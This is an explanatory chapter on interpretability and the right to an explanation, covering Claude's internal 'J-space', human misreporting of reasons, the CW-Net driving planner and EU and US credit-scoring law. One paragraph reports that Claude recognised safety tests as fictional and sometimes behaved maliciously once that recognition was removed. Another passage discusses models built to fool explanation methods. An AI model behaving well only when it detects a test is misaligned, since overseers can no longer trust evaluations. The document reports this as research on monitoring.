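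The researchers found the same division with line length. When Claude continued a text with short lines, it broke them at about the right width, so it must have kept some record of their length. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. When they swapped the forties for the sixties in the J-space, Claude's answer changed to 65, but the swap had no effect on where it broke its lines.

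A question can therefore bring information into the J-space that was not there when the model acted. Even if the model's answer is correct, the process that produced it may differ from the one that produced the behaviour it describes.

In other tasks, the J-space contains the steps the model actually uses. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent there one after another through its layers. When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, similar swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 such questions.

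The study also supports the idea that written steps can help a model reach its answer. When the researchers suppressed the strongest patterns in the J-space, Claude became much worse at school maths problems if it had to answer at once. Its performance fell far less if it could write out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues think the written reasoning held intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

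Some of what the researchers found inside the model did not appear in its answers. In safety tests, patterns for the words "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active, which suggests the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously. It had apparently behaved well partly because it was being tested, which nobody could have learned from its output.

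Reading the J-space would not catch every hidden reason. The method covers only concepts named by a single token, and it produces a list of words without showing how they relate. A habit that training has made automatic may bypass the J-space, as line breaking does. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't consider the method sufficient for monitoring a model.

The study takes its main idea from a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and their questions led to some of the later experiments. The results above concern only what Claude can report and use, so they don't depend on whether it is conscious.

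### People also get their reasons wrong

People's explanations of their own behaviour have similar faults. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). The title reverses Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell.

One of their examples closely resembles the experiments with hints. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The best solution is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident. Most of them then solved the problem within a minute. When asked how they had thought of it, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." Even when Maier pressed them, fewer than a third mentioned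 the swinging cord. Before swinging the cord, he also showed some people a different hint that he knew was useless, and they credited that one.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the one they thought was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair about four times as often as the far-left pair. None gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them.

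The shoppers may have been partly right. If they examined the stockings from left to right, the last pair might really have seemed softer to them. "It felt softer" would then accurately describe one step in their choice, but not explain why that pair felt softer. Maier's subjects are a clearer case of error, because some of them named a cause that had no effect.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often don't observe the causes of their own behaviour. When asked why they chose a pair of stockings or how they solved a puzzle, people answer from a common theory of what usually causes such behaviour. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson found that these reports were about as accurate as the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. Anthropic suggests much the same about Claude, except that Claude learned its theory of addition from text.

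Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report the results of their thinking, including intermediate results. For example, people can give their mother's maiden name but can't describe how they retrieved it. Similarly, in the J-space results, Claude had the totals 21 and 42 available on the way to 49, but those totals don't include how the network obtained them. This suggests that a model should report its intermediate results more reliably than it describes how it calculated them. That is still a hypothesis, since Gurnee and colleagues did not ask Claude to explain its arithmetic, but it fits both the correct reports about learned weights and the false report about carrying the 1.

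### Making the stated concept part of the decision

A model's explanation can always disagree with its decision if the two come from different places. This could not happen if the decision had to pass through the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues took a step in this direction by training a language model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. Suppressing ethics-related words in the J-space undid part of the improvement on a test of deception, so concepts the model had learned to state were affecting what it did.

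Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, built the connection into a car. Their system is called CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network, and comes from MIT and the self-driving company Motional. It modifies the planner, the network that decides where the car should go next:

1. The planner receives a list of the objects around the car and generates 146 possible paths.
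2. The network turns each path, together with the scene, into a long list of numbers that no one can read.
3. In the original planner, a final layer converts these numbers into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score.
4. In CW-Net, a new layer first converts the numbers into values for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A second new layer computes the score from these values alone.

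A screen in the car shows the concept values as percentages. The researchers left the rest of the planner unchanged and trained the two new layers both to match human labels for each scene and to choose the same path as the original planner. In simulation, the new version's driving differed from the original's by less than 1%.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone on a private track. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed that the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with nearly the same rise in that value. The driver's explanation was wrong, and the display had suggested a better one, that the car was reacting as if a stopped vehicle were ahead. The car was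 using an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps.

Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause of the stop, but did not prove that the concept was the cause. The car also tended to slow down at other times when the concept's value rose above 50%, which is good evidence that it was. A more direct test would be to hold the value at zero, as researchers do with features in a language model, and see whether the planner's path changed.

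The display was most useful when the car seemed to be behaving well. The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, yet the display's value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began using self-driving only at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner could not take in information about cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit them. A separate emergency system had stopped the car each time.

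### How far the labels can be trusted

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the concept values are the final layer's only input. This is an advantage over explanations from a separate program, but it guarantees only that the values affect the output. The labels the driver reads may still misdescribe what those values represent.

On scenes held out of training, the labels were right 54% of the time on average. When CW-Net indicated that a concept was present, it was correct in only 23% of cases. The value for cyclists was close to useless, so it would probably have been low whether or not a cyclist was there. The low value was correct as a warning that the planner ignored cyclists in general, but the driver could learn little from it about the particular cyclist ahead.

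Kenny and colleagues regard such failures as informative, since the network may not handle a concept well if it can't separate it from others. The low accuracy also raises doubt about whether the explanations are faithful. CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner, although all its decisions passed through a few values whose labels were often wrong. Those values must carry useful information that their labels don't describe. Training would encourage this, because it adjusted the concept layer partly to reproduce the original planner's choices. A value labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" might partly mean "a place where human drivers slow down", which would explain a high reading where there was no vehicle.

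CW-Net's final layer is also a small network, and the display shows which concepts are active but not how much each one raised or lowered the score. The pneumonia model that doctors could edit had a graph for each term showing what it added to the risk.

In the team's third example from the track, the concept layer ran alongside the original planner and had no influence on it, so its explanations were post-hoc, unlike those of the faithful design. The car had stopped near a passenger pickup spot, and the driver thought this was the reason. The display showed "close to another vehicle", which still led to a correct prediction, because the car set off again once the driver had moved it away from some parked cars.

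### Whether the explanations helped people

Kenny and colleagues showed video of the three events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public. Participants chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, such as the cone being removed. They then watched again with the concept values on screen and answered the same questions. Understanding of the reason improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others, and these people tended to predict better. Improvement could mean switching to the right reason or just becoming more confident in it. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain might have come from seeing the video twice.

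A second study did have a comparison group. Its 100 participants watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person drove the car while CW-Net ran in the background. Half saw the concept values and half saw the car's speed and steering. The table covers events in which the planner's behaviour was surprising. It shows how often a randomly chosen person who saw the concept values would score higher than one who saw speed and steering, if scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

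| Question | Higher score with concepts |
|---|---|
| What information is the car using? | 82% |
| Why is it doing that? | 76% |
| What would it do if something changed? | 67% |

The effect was smallest for prediction, which matters most to a driver who may have to take over. The large effect on the first two questions is partly unsurprising, since the display nearly shows the answer. For ordinary events, the concepts made no significant difference, so they at least didn't mislead people when the car behaved normally.

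These participants watched recordings and had time to think. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept and acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. A driver studying a screen is also not watching the road. No one has shown that the explanations prevent crashes. They may be more useful to engineers, who can look at the record afterwards. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the team also has this use in mind. An engineer who learned that the planner ignored cyclists could fix it before the car needed its emergency brake again.

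## A refused phone contract: what the law requires and what explanation methods supply

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, known in court as CK, asked for the reasoning behind the rating. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, and its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is now the leading judgment on what a company must tell someone in her position.

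Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but it indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

"Equal weighting" would have explained little even if it had been accurate, because the effect of a weight depends on the units of its input. If the lender's neuron gave income and missed payments weights of equal size, a missed payment would cancel out 10,000 of income if the lender measured income in tens of thousands, but only 1,000 if it measured income in thousands.

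The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more. The company appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still disclosed nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had really used the rule it described.

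This list suggests that the company used a table of points rather than a neural network, so it could probably have explained the score fairly easily, but the Court's answer applies to both methods.

### What the Court decided

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Where the English version has "meaningful", the official Dutch version has a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Spanish one for "significant". The Court decided that these meanings complement one another.

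The GDPR allows people to contest a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the EU found that they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision, so they have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

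Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. A vague summary also fails, because it doesn't show how the company used the person's data. The Court added that a company must explain its method even if it is complicated. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

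A company can't refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a general requirement. The Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states. Within weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to alert credit-scoring businesses to the judgment.

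### The AI Act and American credit law

The EU's AI Act contains a similar right. Under *Article 86*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *AI Act update*, by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

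The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions an employee makes based on an AI system's output. However, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

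The start date is not entirely clear, but on a plain reading the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the main requirements for credit scoring and similar systems to 2 December 2027. Those requirements are all in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended list of start dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* contains no exception for it.

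But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that its system won't count as high-risk until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A court may have to decide what this means for someone who asks for an explanation before that date.

In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for official guidelines on Article 86. It argues that companies should explain significant decisions without being asked, and that the explanation should give consumers enough information to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it.

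In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must name the principal reasons it actually relied on, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The regulation's official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, stated that lenders can't avoid this duty by using a model too complex for them to identify the reasons. The duty comes from the Act itself, so in 2026 it still applies even if the agency withdraws its guidance.

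For the applicant who earns 30,000 and has missed one payment, an American lender could write "insufficient income" and "missed payment". An EU company would also have to say something about how it used these facts.

### What would have changed the decision

The Court suggested that a national court could accept, for example, an explanation that tells the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018).

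For the lender's neuron, we can calculate one exactly. The applicant's score is −0.5, and the lender approves scores above 0. With one missed payment, the score reaches 0 when

1.5 × income − 2 − 3 = 0

so income = 5 ÷ 1.5 = 3.333, or 33,333 a year. The lender can tell the applicant: "We would have approved you if your income had been just above 33,333." It could also say that the applicant would have passed with the same income and no missed payment, since the score would then be 1.5.

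With a large network, a program has to search for a change that would lead to approval. It changes the applicant's details slightly, runs the network again, and keeps changes that bring the score closer to approval, with a penalty for large changes. Anyone with access to the network can confirm the result by running the network on the changed details. None of this requires knowing what any neuron represents, so a lender can give a true counterfactual for a network that nobody understands.

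But there are usually many counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to give. Whether 3,333 of extra income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment depends on how the program compares them. The applicant may be able to earn more but can't undo a missed payment.

Some counterfactuals also leave out important facts. Suppose another applicant earns 15,000 and has missed two payments, for a score of −4.75. Without the missed payments, the score would still be −0.75, so a better payment record alone would not lead to approval, but an income above 46,667 would. If the lender gives the shortest explanation, it will mention only income, although the missed payments took 4 points off the score.

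A counterfactual also does not reliably predict whether a future application will succeed. The neuron approves this applicant at any income above 33,333, but a network might approve the same person at 34,000 and refuse them at 37,000. If the applicant earns more by changing jobs, a network that also uses time in the current job as an input may lower the score because that time is now shorter. The lender may also retrain the model, which can raise or lower the income an applicant needs.

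### Dividing the score between the facts

Another common method divides a result among the facts that led to it. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in 1953 as a fair way to share gains among people who work together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted it to explain models and called their version SHAP.

The calculation compares the applicant with a reference applicant. Suppose the reference applicant earns 40,000 and has no missed payments, which gives a score of 3. We replace the reference applicant's details with the real applicant's, one at a time, and record how much each replacement changes the score. We do this in every possible order and average the changes for each detail.

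| Order | Change due to income | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 3 to 1.5, or −1.5 | 1.5 to −0.5, or −2 |
| Missed payment first | 1 to −0.5, or −1.5 | 3 to 1, or −2 |

The Shapley values are −1.5 for income and −2 for the missed payment. They add up to −3.5, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

The order makes no difference here because the neuron just adds up its inputs. The order does matter if we explain the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If we lower the income first, the lender still approves the applicant, and adding the missed payment then causes the refusal. If we add the missed payment first, lowering the income causes the refusal. Each fact changes the result by −1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.5. The two facts therefore contributed equally to the decision,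 although the missed payment contributed more to the score.

Inputs also interact inside a network, so the order usually matters there. With 20 inputs, a program would have to consider more than a million combinations of old and new details, so it often estimates the values from a sample.

The result also depends on the reference applicant. The commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing the principal reasons for a low credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants. For the lender's neuron, both comparisons give Shapley values. The averages below are invented.

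| Comparison group | Average income | Average missed payments | Effect of income | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who passed narrowly | 26,000 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| All applicants | 45,000 | 0.5 | −2.25 | −1.0 |

On the first comparison, the missed payment is the only reason for the refusal and income counts in the applicant's favour, while on the second, income is the main reason. Both calculations are correct, and the lender could use either. An applicant who hears only about the missed payment will not learn that another 3,334 of income would have been enough for approval.

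### Methods that disagree

Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including records of German loan applicants. The methods often gave different answers about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the result. Data scientists told the researchers they had no principled way to resolve these conflicts, and many relied on the method they knew or liked best.

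Two correct methods can give different results for the lender's neuron. One reports how much each input would change the score if it rose by one unit, which is 1.5 for income and −2 for missed payments. The other multiplies each weight by the applicant's own figure to show how much that input adds to the score, which is 4.5 for income and −2 for missed payments. If the lender gives the applicant a chart of either result without saying what the numbers measure, the applicant can easily misread it.

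A company could also manipulate these methods to hide discrimination. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of a real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race or sex when judging real people but used a harmless input whenever they detected an artificial example. The explanations therefore often pointed to the harmless input. This is a good reason not to let a company's own explanation settle a complaint about discrimination.

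### What Shapley values cannot tell an applicant

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the values must add up to the whole difference from the reference, as −1.5 and −2 add up to −3.5. Second, if a model is the sum of two smaller models, the values for the whole model must be the sums of the values for the smaller ones. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

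The reason such methods can fail is easy to see in the lender's example. The Shapley calculation used the scores of only four applicants:

| | No missed payments | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 40,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Earns 30,000 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Now suppose a network gives these four people the same scores, but for anyone with one missed payment, its score falls as income rises from 30,000 to 35,000 and rises after that. The Shapley values are still −1.5 and −2. A raise of 4,000 would get the applicant approved by the neuron but would lower the network's score. Someone who had only the Shapley values could not tell which model had made the decision, and so could not advise the applicant whether a small raise would help.

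Bilodeau and colleagues prove that using more reference applicants doesn't remove the problem. For models as flexible as neural networks, no way of interpreting these values is guaranteed to be better than guessing when predicting whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the result. The same applies to some questions about whether the model depends on an input at all.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that Shapley values are usually misleading. It also doesn't apply to someone who knows that the model is a simple weighted sum like the lender's neuron. But a refused applicant needs an answer that is right for one decision, and a lender with a flexible network can't guarantee that from Shapley values alone.

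Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question before testing the model directly. If the applicant wants to know whether a raise of 4,000 would help, the lender can run the network with an income of 34,000. This single calculation gives a definite answer. The test is also a counterfactual, which supports the Court's suggestion.

### Cause, justification and a way to respond

People who ask why a lender refused them may want to know what caused the decision, whether it was justified, or what they can do about it. These questions need different answers. Suppose CK had learned that her address lowered her score. She would have known one cause of the refusal and could have checked whether the company had the right address. But she might still have thought it unfair for the company to judge her by where she lives, and she could hardly have been expected to move house to get a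 €10 phone contract.

The GDPR, as the Court interprets it, requires companies to explain in outline what caused a decision so that people can contest it. American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for their decision. Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the role AI played in it. None of these laws requires the explanation to prove that the decision was justified, but others, such as those against discrimination, may require a company to defend its use of a factor if someone challenges it.

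The table shows what an applicant could get from each method if the lender used a large network.

| Method | Cause | Justification | Changing or contesting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing all the weights | Complete but unreadable | None | Useful only to an expert |
| Counterfactual | Identifies facts that made a difference | None | Shows a change that would have worked at the time |
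| Shapley values | Divide the result, relative to a chosen reference | None | Can suggest data to check, but are an unreliable guide to what to change |
| Tracing features and circuits | Identifies part of the internal process | None | Could reveal that the network relied on something unlawful |

The "justification" column is empty because all four methods describe only the model, and a justification also depends on facts about the world. To defend its use of missed payments, the lender needs evidence that people who miss payments repay less often, and a reason to think it fair to treat this applicant like other people who have missed payments. Even a perfectly readable model has this limitation, as the misleading asthma graph in the pneumonia model showed.

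A list of the data the company used often helps more than any of these methods in contesting a decision. If the missed payment belonged to somebody else with the same name, the applicant can get the record corrected without knowing how much it affected the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU treats access to this data as a separate right, which applies even if the company has explained its logic well.

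So the law requires much less than a full account of a network's features and circuits. A company could probably satisfy the Court with a list of the data it used, a plain description of how the main items affect the score, and one or two counterfactuals tested on the actual model. The description is the hardest part for a large network, because a short statement such as "a higher income raises your score" may be false for some applicants. The company would have to check that the statement is true for the customer who asked.

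### Are people's reasons any better?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold automated systems to an unfairly high standard. Nobody asks for a scan of a loan officer's brain, and courts accept written reasons from judges and officials without knowing what went on in their heads. Those reasons may also be wrong, since people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), people evaluating a man and a woman for the job of police chief tended to decide that the job required whichever strengths the man had, education or street experience.

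This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of every calculation in a network. But an official's written reasons are useful even if they don't accurately report the official's thoughts. If a loan officer writes that the applicant missed a payment in March, the applicant can show a receipt, and a manager can decide whether one missed payment justifies a refusal. Other applicants can complain if the officer approved someone with the same record. By giving a reason, the officer accepts a standard that others can apply to this decision and later ones.

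A plausible paragraph that a language model writes about a network's score is not a reason in the official's sense unless the lender agrees to be bound by it. The network will score the next applicant exactly as it would have without the paragraph. To be bound by the paragraph, the lender has to check it against the network and change the decision if the stated reason is false. The GDPR's right to human intervention matters here because someone must have the authority to do this.

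Written reasons can still hide prejudice, as the police chief experiment suggests. When people make the decisions, investigators usually have to look for prejudice in the pattern of many decisions. They can do the same with a network, and they can also run it again on the same applicant with only one detail changed. They can't easily do that with a loan officer, who would remember the file. It is reasonable to ask for better evidence of what caused a decision from a company that uses a network than from an official, because the company can get that evidence far more easily.

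The number of people affected is another reason to ask for more. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants at one branch, but a scoring company may supply the same faulty score to many businesses, so a customer refused by one may be refused by the next.
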